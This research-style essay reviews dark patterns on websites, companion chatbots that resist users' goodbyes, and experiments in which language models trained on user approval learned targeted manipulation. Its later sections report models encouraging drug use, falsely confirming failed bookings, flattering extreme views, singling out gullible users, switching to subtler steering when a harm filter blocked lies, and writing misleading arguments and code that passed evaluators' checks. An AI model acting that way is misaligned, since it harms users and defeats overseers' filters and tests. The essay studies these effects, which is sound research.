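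None of these tactics made people's mood significantly worse, and the hidden price and the false scarcity improved it. People who hadn't seen the hidden price had little reason to be annoyed by it, but the false scarcity message, "ACT FAST!", was hard to miss. Consumers in Isaac and Grayson's survey had said they distrusted "limited time" offers, so people may dislike a tactic in principle and still enjoy it when it is used on them.

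Obstruction didn't significantly affect mood either, though some of the people who encountered it had to sit through two 15-second countdowns. This is some evidence that delay alone doesn't explain the earlier backlash. But the average includes people who accepted immediately and never saw a countdown, so it could hide irritation among the rest.

The most deceptive tactic was a confusing question. After making their choice, half of the participants were asked whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third answered yes, which signed them up, but only half of those knew afterwards that they had accepted. Participants who spent longer on the question were less interested in joining further research. Working out the trick may have irritated them, or slow readers may just have been tired of the survey.

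### How costly an alienated customer has to be

The figures from the first experiment can be put into the score formula, g − d × c. Here g is the share of people who accept, counting those who quit as refusals, and d is the share who quit. Quitting is the clearest sign in the data that the firm has lost a customer, though it isn't the same as detection. The penalty c is whatever the firm loses from each departure beyond the missed sale, such as future purchases. It is easiest to measure in sign-ups, so a penalty of 2 means that this extra loss equals what two sign-ups bring in.

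The break-even penalty is

(37.2 − 25.5) / (11.1 − 1.5) ≈ 1.2

The mild version is therefore more profitable when each departure costs the firm more than about 1.2 times the value of a sign-up, or about $60 if a sign-up is worth $50.

| Cost of each departure, in sign-ups | Plain | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 25.5 | 37.2 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 24.0 | 26.1 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 22.5 | 14.9 |
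| 5 | 11.3 | 18.1 | −18.5 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 10.7 | −74.3 |

The scores are net sign-ups per 100 people. A firm that sells one product to strangers loses little when somebody leaves, so it would do best with the aggressive version. A bank or a large retailer, which may earn far more from a customer over the years than from one sign-up, would do better with the mild version. The plain offer scores highest only if one departure offsets more than about 9.6 sign-ups, and that figure is uncertain because it depends on the nine people who quit the mild version.

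Using angry comments instead of departures as d raises the break-even penalty to about 1.75 sign-ups. The assumption that every sign-up is worth the same matters more. People who gave in after six screens of pressure might well cancel sooner than people who accepted on the first screen. If sign-ups from the aggressive version were worth a fifth less than those from the mild version, the break-even penalty would fall below half a sign-up. If they were worth a third less, the mild version would earn more even if departures cost nothing.

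### What the experiments leave open about profits

Nobody in these experiments paid anything, and there was no actual plan that they could cancel. Luguri and Strahilevitz infer from the lack of backlash that firms using mild dark patterns make "substantial profits". They also presume that dark patterns are spreading because firms' secret A/B tests have shown them to be profitable. In a 2019 draft, they called this a "hunch" and said that firms have good reason to keep such results secret.

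The inference is reasonable, but sign-ups can be a poor guide to revenue. In the second experiment, 74% of participants said they would be at least somewhat likely to cancel after the free month. Strahilevitz thinks far fewer would have done so, which is plausible because people forget. The hidden price might also have annoyed them when the first bill arrived, long after the researchers had measured their mood. A firm that judged the tactic by sign-ups would miss that annoyance too.

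Having to enter payment details can also deter buyers. Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, built a fictitious trading website that sold a financial product and asked buyers to pay immediately. Dark patterns made people more willing to buy, but fewer of them completed the purchase when they had to enter payment details. Dark patterns should therefore be most profitable for firms that already have a customer's card on file.

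### Who is vulnerable

Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more likely than more educated people to accept the plan when the offer used dark patterns, but not when it was plain. After they accounted for income and other characteristics, the difference remained significant only for the mild dark patterns. Perhaps education helps people recognize a misleading button but does little to help them resist a long series of obstacles, which wears people down regardless of education.

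In the second experiment, dark patterns raised acceptance of the plan from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with no education beyond high school, and from 17.8% to 22% among people with a bachelor's degree or more. The less educated group was more vulnerable if vulnerability is measured by the increase in acceptance, but not if it is measured by the final rate.

Later work mostly finds smaller differences between groups. Zac and colleagues found that people were about equally susceptible regardless of income and education, and to some degree age. They also cite a 2020 study of mobile apps by Di Geronimo and colleagues, which found no link between people's ability to detect dark patterns and their age, employment or education. *Identifying Deceptive Patterns Across Three Age Groups* (2026) reports that the same study found dark patterns in 95% of the apps it examined, and that users were generally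 unaware of them.

The app study measured whether people could spot a dark pattern, while Luguri and Strahilevitz measured whether people gave in to one, so their findings don't directly contradict each other. Education might help people refuse an offer they don't need without helping them see how a website is pushing it. Luguri and Strahilevitz's findings conflict more directly with those of Zac and colleagues, though a financial product and an identity-theft protection plan may appeal to different people.

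Strahilevitz's later research also found effects across the population. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes an experiment in which more than 1,700 people signed up for a realistic but fake video streaming service and made six privacy choices. The researchers told half of them to protect their privacy as well as they could. Repeated prompts, less visible information, changed defaults and extra clicks still led many of these people to give up more data. The effects appeared among rich and poor, young and old, and at every level of education.

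These people had a clear goal and a reason to be careful, though that doesn't mean they recognized each tactic. Still, their results weaken the idea that being wary keeps users safe. A user can realize that a website is trying to collect their data and still miss the setting that allows it, or get tired of refusing.

### Whether websites have become subtler

If firms select designs by A/B testing, those with valuable customers should gradually drop aggressive dark patterns and keep mild ones. Checking this requires counts of the same tactics on the same websites over many years, and few such counts exist. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025), a study of privacy policies and cookie banners, notes that banners change through A/B testing and that audits at a single point in time miss these changes.

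Most of the available counts cover a single point in time. A 2019 study that Luguri and Strahilevitz cite found dark patterns on more than 11% of about 11,000 shopping sites. A later European Commission study, summarized by the website Deceptive Patterns, found them on 97% of the most popular websites and apps in the European Union. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the gap between them is weak evidence of growth. In the European study, the most common tactics were hidden information, visual emphasis on the firm's preferred option, and preselected choices, all of which are fairly mild. But the next most common were nagging and difficult cancellation, which users can hardly miss.

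Large firms with loyal customers use obstructive designs too. In 2019, Luguri and Strahilevitz found that people who bought one month of Sony's PlayStation Plus were enrolled in automatic renewal by default, and that the instructions for turning it off led through at least five screens. Sony presumably had plenty of future business to lose, so either the annoyance lost it little business or nobody had measured the loss.

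Cookie banners provide better evidence of change. Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, crawled 14,000 websites in 2025 and extracted banners from about 2,000 of them. Earlier researchers had found banners with an accept button and no way to refuse. Singh and colleagues found no such banners, which they attribute to large fines. They argue that dark patterns have evolved into "more subtle and legally ambiguous forms".

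Some of the newer forms are very subtle. In one part of the study, 58% of domains kept setting third-party cookies after the visitor had refused them, which nobody would notice without technical tools. Others are blatant, such as a German site's €4 charge for refusing tracking. The newer forms are all harder for regulators to catch or clearly prohibit, but users don't overlook all of them. Singh and colleagues also looked for tactics that earlier tools did not check for, so some of these may be old tactics that nobody had counted.

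Research in California also points to regulators. *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) found that the process for opting out of the sale of personal information had improved since the state strengthened its privacy law, but that some websites may be exploiting ambiguities in the rules. This looks like the predicted process, except that regulators rather than users detect the manipulation. Firms seem to give up practices that a regulator can identify and punish, and keep or invent ones it can't. This is not evidence that ordinary users' annoyance has the same effect.

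Advertising has moved more clearly toward concealment. Online advertisers once relied mainly on banner ads, which are easy to recognize as ads. Many now also buy native ads, which imitate the articles or posts around them. Marketing researchers often attribute this shift to people's growing skepticism toward obvious advertising, an explanation close to the prediction. But ad-blocking software and small phone screens also made banners less attractive, and either could have encouraged the shift without any increase in skepticism.

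Native ads are hard to recognize. In an Austrian experiment, 156 students looked at a news page with an article praising an invented sportswear brand. Among those whose version carried the label "Paid advertisement", 82% did not recognize it. The label alone didn't make readers significantly more skeptical, but it did when a pop-up had warned them beforehand that some articles come from sources that are not independent. The students were mostly women in a communication program, so the exact figure may not apply to other readers, though media students might be expected to do better than most.

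Readers' low recognition of native ads explains why the ads could survive among skeptical readers, but not why advertisers adopted them. Publishers' records could help settle that if they showed that banners lost clicks fastest among readers who had learned to recognize them, and that advertisers then moved their money to native ads.

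## Companion chatbots that resist a user's goodbye

Unlike a website, a chatbot can reply when a user announces that they are leaving. De Freitas and colleagues studied these exchanges by searching old chats, auditing six apps and running three experiments with 3,458 American adults. They measured how long manipulative replies kept people talking and how much the replies put people off, so their results can be used to estimate which replies different metrics would reward.

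### What the apps reply

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three collections of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". These appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in each of the other two collections. The share rose above half in the longest conversations. Longer conversations have more room for any given word, but the most engaged users probably do say goodbye most often, which gives the chatbot a chance to resist.

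For the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user. After four exchanges they sent a ready-made goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of them classified the app's reply. They did this 200 times on each app. Manipulative replies made up 59% of the total on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave none. (Across all 1,200 goodbyes, Flourish's included, the figure is 31%.)

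| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Plea | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Demand for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hook | "I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Restraint | The chatbot grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the conversation | 3% |

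The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

### How long the replies kept people

In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4, and then sent a ready-made goodbye. Jessie answered with a kind farewell or with one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. They earned a little extra for staying, but didn't know this beforehand.

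The last two columns below come from a smaller sample of 250 participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply. Two of the researchers read their messages.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Pushed back | Answered politely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind farewell | 16 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Hook | 98 | 3.6 | 4% | 22% |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 33% | 44% |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 11% | 39% |
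| Leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 6% | 55% |
| Plea | 42 | 0.9 | 21% | 54% |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer than the kind farewell did and drew more messages from them. De Freitas and colleagues' headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is for messages sent after the hook. The multiple is large partly because people who got the kind farewell sent almost no messages. In absolute terms, the hook added about 82 seconds and 3.4 messages.

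A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hook with a neutral farewell after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation. The hook worked about equally well after both, so it seems to work even when the user has little relationship with the chatbot.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat in the first experiment, participants rated how angry, curious and guilty they had felt when Jessie's last reply appeared, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. In a mediation analysis, the researchers used these ratings to estimate how much each reply changed a feeling, and how much engagement rose with that feeling when the other feelings were held constant. Multiplying the two estimates gives the part of the extra engagement that the feeling may explain.

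Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on time, messages and words. Changes in curiosity weakened the plea's effect, perhaps because a needy chatbot made people less interested in what it would say next. Anger explained part of the extra messages and words after all five replies, but none of the extra time. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of these effects. The second experiment supports the enjoyment result more directly. People who got the hook expected no more enjoyment from continuing than people who got the neutral farewell, though they were 15 to 18 points more curious on a 100-point scale.

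A participant who typed "Are you threatening me?" was resisting, but a company that counts messages would record that reply as a gain. Until the session ends, users who detect the threat and object to it raise the company's count, so it has no reason to make the threat subtler.

Anger was probably not the main reason people wrote back, though. Only about 15% of the 250 participants pushed back, while 43% answered politely and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Even after the plea, polite answers were more than twice as common as hostile ones. One participant reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough." The questionnaire had no question about politeness, so the mediation analysis couldn't account for it. Participants also rated their anger after the chat, and some may have become angry because they had spent time arguing. And if anger reliably produced messages, the plea should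 have produced many, since it drew the second-most pushback of the five, but it produced the fewest.

Noticing the manipulation seems to affect hooks differently. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announces a talk by De Freitas, people who perceive manipulative intent show less curiosity-driven engagement. The announcement gives no figures. But if the effect is substantial, the app immediately loses engagement when a user sees through "one more thing", so even a company that looks only at the current session has a reason to disguise its hooks.

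### Which replies put people off

The last experiment measured backlash. Its 1,137 participants imagined using an app from a fictional company, Companiona, and read a two-line exchange in which the user says goodbye and the chatbot replies. They then rated on a scale from 0 to 100 whether they would quit the app, whether they would speak badly of it, and whether the company was legally liable or deserved a lawsuit. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the plain goodbye.

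| Reply | Would quit | Would speak badly of it | Company is liable | Company deserves a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 46 | 35 | 58 | 17 |
| Hook | 43 | 36 | 64 | 17 |
| Leaving too soon | 48 | 39 | 66* | 16 |
| Demand for an answer | 60* | 52* | 61 | 20 |
| Plea | 70* | 62* | 76* | 31* |
| Restraint | 74* | 67* | 76* | 37* |

The plea and the restraint did badly on every measure, but the hook did no worse than the plain goodbye on any. The one significant result for "You're leaving already?" may be due to chance, since the table contains 20 comparisons and about one in 20 would be significant by chance alone.

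Participants rated all five replies as more manipulative than the plain goodbye, and this rating was generally the best predictor of backlash. With the hook too, people who found it more manipulative were more inclined to quit. Yet the hook didn't raise the average intention to quit, so something else about it must have offset this effect. The plain goodbye was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", so the hook may have seemed friendlier, and it might have done worse against a warm farewell.

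De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when a chatbot uses a hook. The ratings are compatible with this, because it is much easier to rate a two-line exchange as somewhat manipulative when answering a questionnaire than to notice the manipulation in the middle of a conversation.

Some of the backlash went beyond what participants said they would do. After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's goodbye on Reddit, and others joined in, calling the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive". This kind of complaint could put off people who have never used the app, and it wouldn't show up in any measure of the session that caused it.

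### Counting a session and counting months

An optimizer choosing between these five replies and a plain goodbye, based only on the current session, would pick the hook, whether it measured time or messages. Its second choice would be the restraint, which people resent most, and its last would be the plain goodbye.

If a chatbot is optimized only to keep customers for several months, the extra seconds don't count. Judging by people's stated intentions, this optimization would remove the restraint, the plea and the demand. It would not clearly favor a plain goodbye over the hook or "You're leaving already?", so either of those could remain.

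Many companies presumably care about both time and retention. Consider a metric that adds up all conversation over three months. Assume that each user chats for 20 minutes a day and always says goodbye, that the replies never lose their effect, and that anyone they drive away quits at the start. A reply that adds s seconds to each conversation then pays off only if the share of users it drives away is below

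s / (1,200 + s)

This limit is 2.1% for the plea, 3.2% for the demand and 3.8% for the restraint.

Nobody knows how many users these replies drive away, so the table below uses several guesses. Each column assumes that a 10-point rise in the intention to quit makes a different percentage of users quit. Rises that weren't statistically significant count as zero. The entries are changes in total conversation time compared with a plain goodbye.

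| Reply | No one quits | 1 in 100 | 2.5 in 100 | 5 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook | +6.8% | +6.8% | +6.8% | +6.8% |
| Restraint | +3.9% | +1.0% | −3.4% | −10.7% |
| Demand for an answer | +3.3% | +1.8% | −0.5% | −4.2% |
| Leaving too soon | +2.3% | +2.3% | +2.3% | +2.3% |
| Plea | +2.2% | −0.3% | −4.1% | −10.3% |

The first column is also what a company would see if its metric window closed before anyone quit.

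The hook scores highest in every column, with or without a backlash, so the restraint and "You're leaving already?" illustrate the prediction better. The restraint scores higher than the question if nobody quits, but falls below it once the restraint drives away about 1.6% of users. If an optimizer could choose only among these two and a plain, honest goodbye, a longer window would move it from the blatant restraint to the milder, weaker question, but not to the goodbye.

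Some of these assumptions favor manipulation too much. Real users don't always say goodbye, and if they did so in one conversation out of five, the limit for the plea would fall to about 0.4%. Regular users would probably also learn that the "one more thing" is never very interesting. On the other hand, people who intend to quit don't always do so, and these participants had no attachment to the app they were imagining. Their score of 46 for the plain goodbye can hardly mean that nearly half of users would quit over it.

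Records of which users left would settle much of this, but none of the companies seems to have published any. Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that Character.AI is now bankrupt, but companies fail for too many reasons for this to count as evidence about how its chatbots handled goodbyes.

A company could also move to subtler tactics just by reading the research, without running any tests. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas urged apps to reconsider these tactics, or at least to "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others". A manager who followed the second suggestion based on the results would drop the messages that plead with users and keep the ones that use a hook.

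### Where the replies come from

The apps in the audit had not gone very far in this direction. Both the session metric and the three-month metric favor the hook, yet hooks were less common than pleas and only slightly more common than restraint. The most common tactic was mild, which fits the prediction better. But a single audit can't show whether the apps were becoming subtler, and quite possibly nobody had optimized their goodbyes.

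De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies came from training, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. The models may also have picked them up from human writing, where clingy lovers are common. The restraint reply reads like role-play, with the arm-grabbing written as a stage direction. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and the people who wrote those characters may have made some of them possessive on purpose.

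That can't be the whole explanation. Chai also offers many characters and had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps, while Replika, which gives each user a single companion, had more than twice Chai's rate. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern either, since PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads, and their rates included both the highest and the lowest. Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave without resistance. But it is a mental health app owned by a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras, so its behavior could have several causes.

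The audit would also have missed an app that treats some users differently from others, because the researchers started each conversation afresh and the apps had only four messages to learn from. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of Character.AI, Replika and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, criticizes audits with fixed prompts for this reason. It inferred, for example, that GPT-4.1 asked users fewer follow-up questions over four weeks, and that Replika gave more advice to users who had bonded with it.

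### Users who are already attached

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments independently, but newer evidence comes from people in long relationships with chatbots. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. One woman tried to break up with a Character.AI companion that had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself. She left, and told the researchers she was scared to try another AI relationship. In this case the company lost a customer through coercion, and its competitors probably lost a potential one.

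Milder appeals were more successful. Another participant had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the chatbot's farewell "made me second-guess everything". Participants said they felt obliged to look after their companions. Guilt did not explain the results after 15 minutes with Jessie, but it may matter a great deal after a year. If so, the experiments underestimate how strongly a plea can affect an attached user.

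Attached users may also notice the influence and not mind. One woman, who had been with her companion for more than a year, suspected that his unprompted messages were partly "the platform trying to nudge me into chatting", but thought he might need the company. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of how people react to chatbots' dark patterns, similarly found that some participants knowingly accepted the manipulation because they liked the comfort or validation, though more participants rejected it.

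When one user in Chen and Hiniker's study left for school, his companion did not resist. It told him to enjoy his day and added, "tonight, when you're done studying, I want to hear how it all went." A metric based on return visits would probably reward this message more than a plea to stay. Few users would object to it, and it is debatable whether it is manipulation.

Washington State legislators have restricted some of these replies. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists techniques that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, under rules that seem to apply mainly to minors. The techniques include prompting the user to return for companionship and simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to leave, which describes the plea almost exactly. The hook doesn't simulate distress, but a ban on discouraging breaks might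 cover it. A regulator would first have to argue that "one more thing" discourages users from taking breaks.

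## Language models trained on user approval

De Freitas and colleagues' audit couldn't show whether anyone had optimized the companion apps' goodbyes. In a training experiment, researchers run the optimizer themselves and compare the same model before and after training. They can also penalize obvious manipulation and see what the model does instead.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. These ratings appeal to AI companies as training data because users supply them for free, whereas professional annotators have to be paid.

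### Training on simulated ratings

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model talks with many simulated users, each in a different situation.
2. The simulated users rate its replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers label the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth "thumbs down", and discard the rest.
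4. Training makes the model more likely to reply as it did in the first group and less likely to reply as it did in the second.

The updated model then went through another round, until its ratings stopped rising. Nothing in this loop mentions manipulation.

The researchers trained a separate model in each of four settings. At first, they made all users gameable, meaning that harmful or deceptive replies could lead them to give positive feedback.

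| Setting | What the user does | What the model learned to do | Mean rating before | Mean rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Confides an urge, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage it | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking assistance | Asks for a booking, which fails out of the user's sight | Claim that it succeeded | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action advice | Asks whether to do something risky | Play down the risk | 8.35 | 9.50 |
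| Political questions | Asks for an opinion while hinting at their own | Agree, however extreme the view | 6.76 | 9.62 |

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of its advice about risky actions. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The trained model told a chef with a history of heroin use that "a small hit" before a food critic's visit was a great idea. It encouraged a transplant patient to skip the medicine that prevents organ rejection.

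Most of this influence was blatant, and nothing pushed it to be subtler. Users in the therapy conversations wanted encouragement and gave higher ratings when they got it, so optimization settled on influence that people notice and like.

The booking assistant was more deceptive. Users rated it poorly when it admitted an error, and they couldn't see that a booking attempt had failed, so a false confirmation scored well. The conversation ended long before users could arrive at the restaurant and find they had no table, so any anger would have come too late to affect the score.

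### When only a few users are gameable

Most people who confide in a chatbot about an addiction presumably don't want it to recommend drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of gameable users and users who preferred compassionate replies that set limits. The model could read a short profile of each user's character traits, and these differed between the groups. Gameable users had traits such as believing that the chatbot's advice is infallible, while the others were independent.

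Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving well with everyone else. The researchers showed this with two versions of a restaurant owner who keeps losing his temper, which differed only in their character traits. The model offered to help the independent owner explore the causes of his anger, but told the gullible one that his staff and family were "weak and incompetent" and that he should yell at them more often.

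The table below gives the average ratings of three versions of the therapy model.

| Version of the model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained only with gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

The second row shows how severely the other users punished manipulation. If the model had to treat all users alike, replacing its original behavior with the second row's would raise its average rating only if more than about 55% of users were gameable. If only 2% were, the average would fall from 6.74 to 1.56, so resistance by most users would have been enough to eliminate the manipulation.

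Targeting removes this protection. The model trained with 2% gameable users had an average rating of 7.13 across the whole population, slightly better than before training. Almost nine-tenths of that improvement came from higher ratings by ordinary users. A company that tracked only the average would conclude that its product had improved modestly.

So resistance by 98% of users changed whom the model manipulated but did little to make the manipulation subtler. The advice to the gullible restaurant owner was as crude as anything in the first experiment. An investigator who read his conversation would recognize the problem immediately, but would first have to find it among the conversations of the other 98%.

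It is also doubtful that the gameable users failed to detect anything. Williams and colleagues point out that, although their profiles included the word "gullible," these users consistently rewarded approval of what they already wanted to do. Real people like this might know that a chatbot is humoring them. The experiment varied whether users liked harmful encouragement but did not measure whether they noticed that it was steering them.

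In further tests, half of the users were gameable and the researchers changed the clues. When the only difference in the profiles was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target the red-lovers even faster than it had learned to target the gullible. (The researchers suspect that describing a user as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful at first.)

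The model targeted users less accurately without profiles. When the users' opening messages were identical or only subtly different, it had to rely on how they responded. It behaved harmfully in about 75% of conversations with gameable users, but also in about 20% of conversations with other users. Such mistakes would expose the manipulation to people who object to it. A company that kept less information about its users might therefore receive more complaints about the same problem, which would help anyone trying to find it.

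### A filter that replaced lies with steering

Williams and colleagues then tried to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to identify harmful conversations and removed them from the training data, even if users had rated them highly. They tested several versions of this filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that added the rejected conversations to the thumbs-down examples. The filters often reduced harmful behavior, but none worked well in every setting.

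In booking assistance, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but wondered whether reading subtitles for several films would be tiring. The model's attempt to look up the festival had just failed. The version trained without a filter invented a price and offered to book the ticket. The version trained with a filter didn't mention the error, agreed that subtitles can be tiring, and suggested starting with a shorter film or a trailer.

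In the score formula given at the start, the filter acts as a heavy penalty on whatever it detects. It detected false confirmations much more reliably than discouragement, so discouragement scored better. The filter also had advantages over a real user, because it could see the failed booking attempt and had been instructed to count hiding an error from the user as deception.

The pressure toward subtler behavior came entirely from this filter. The simulated users couldn't see the error with or without the filter, and they could not catch a lie and punish it. The result is good evidence that an optimizer can find a subtler substitute when something penalizes an obvious tactic. The experiment did not test whether annoyed users would supply such a penalty.

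The substitute was also easy to learn, because the model had sometimes cast doubt on whether users should book even without the filter. Training only had to strengthen that tendency. Some users had also raised doubts themselves. Agreeing that subtitles can be tiring is an ordinary answer to the user's question, but it was manipulative here because the model used it to avoid admitting the failure.

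In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares this process to "whack a mole", in which each detector removes one form of manipulation and the incentive produces another. He says users would eventually discover a false booking, while the steering is harder to detect. That seems right, though nobody has tested how often real people notice the steering. It may also do less damage in each case, since missing a film festival is usually better than traveling to one without a ticket.

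The filter did not make the model subtler in every setting, and the clearest shift to a subtler tactic occurred in only one of the four. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. After filtered training, the model agreed with a truck driver that smoking was a necessary tool for his job, and with another user that the state should decide who may marry and have children. Both replies are easy to recognize as sycophancy.

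### Scores on standard tests

Williams and colleagues also checked whether publicly available tests would reveal what the models had learned. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user hints at an answer. Another measures how much its feedback on a piece of work changes when the user says they wrote it, like it or dislike it. A toxicity test has the model complete each of 400 sentences 25 times and counts the sentences with at least one toxic completion. Higher scores are worse on all three.

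| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

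The model that lied about bookings got the same scores as the original. The model that targeted 2% of users did very slightly better than the original, and the one that gave dangerous advice did better still. Only the therapy model trained entirely on gameable users and the political model scored noticeably worse than the original, and only on two of the three tests.

The fourth row is the most worrying. The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into this model's training data, which gave it the best sycophancy-in-answers and toxicity scores in the table. But this hardly reduced its harmful behavior in therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. A developer who relied on the tests would wrongly conclude that the safety training had worked.

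Despite the low scores, the harmful behavior spread beyond the situations used in training. The model trained to give advice about risky actions also lied about bookings, a task it hadn't been trained on, and this raised its average rating on that task from 2.91 to 7.68. The tests probably missed the problem because they resemble neither situation and don't include the cues that trigger the targeted behavior, such as a profile of a dependent user. Tests built around vulnerable users would be more likely to detect it.

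### Human evaluators with limited time

All of these users were simulated. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used paid evaluators to test whether training on approval also produces models that fool real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to train chatbots. Developers collect people's judgments of a model's replies, train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those judgments, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from the reward model.

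The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but it was too long to read carefully in that time. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

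The researchers used two reward models for the story questions. One was a general model trained on ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies, and the other was a specialized model trained on judgments of similar arguments about stories. "Wrong answers approved" in the table covers only questions that the language model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Stories, general reward | Stories, specialized reward | Programming |
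|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the specialized reward, the evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. They put in no less effort than before, using the full three minutes on the stories both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

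Training made the model's errors harder to spot. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations and statistics more convincing. Incorrect programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but some from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full official tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, even though evaluators could easily see it was wrong.

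The programming task comes close to the predicted process. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote 2.4 tests on average, nearly always simple ones, so the researchers rewarded the model during training whenever its program passed the two simplest official tests. The model lost its reward for errors that a typical person would catch but not for errors that only a harder test would catch, and the harder-to-catch errors persisted. No human evaluator took part in the training, but the reward imitated what human evaluators notice, and the trained model's programs fooled evaluators who wrote their own tests.

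These evaluators differed from users who resist manipulation. They were paid to check facts, rejected answers because they thought them wrong, and had no reason to feel that their freedom was under threat. Unreadable code can mislead people without being manipulation in any ordinary sense, but inventing a quotation to support a false answer is clearly manipulation.

### Problems with the story experiment

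Wen and colleagues present these results as the result of normal training practices. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute this. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model didn't have enough of the text to determine the answer. The reward model was not given any of the story, so its scores could reflect how convincing an argument sounded but not whether it was correct.

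When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. It now increased with the reward instead of falling. They tested only the general reward and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose.

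The programming experiment has a milder version of the problem. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect.

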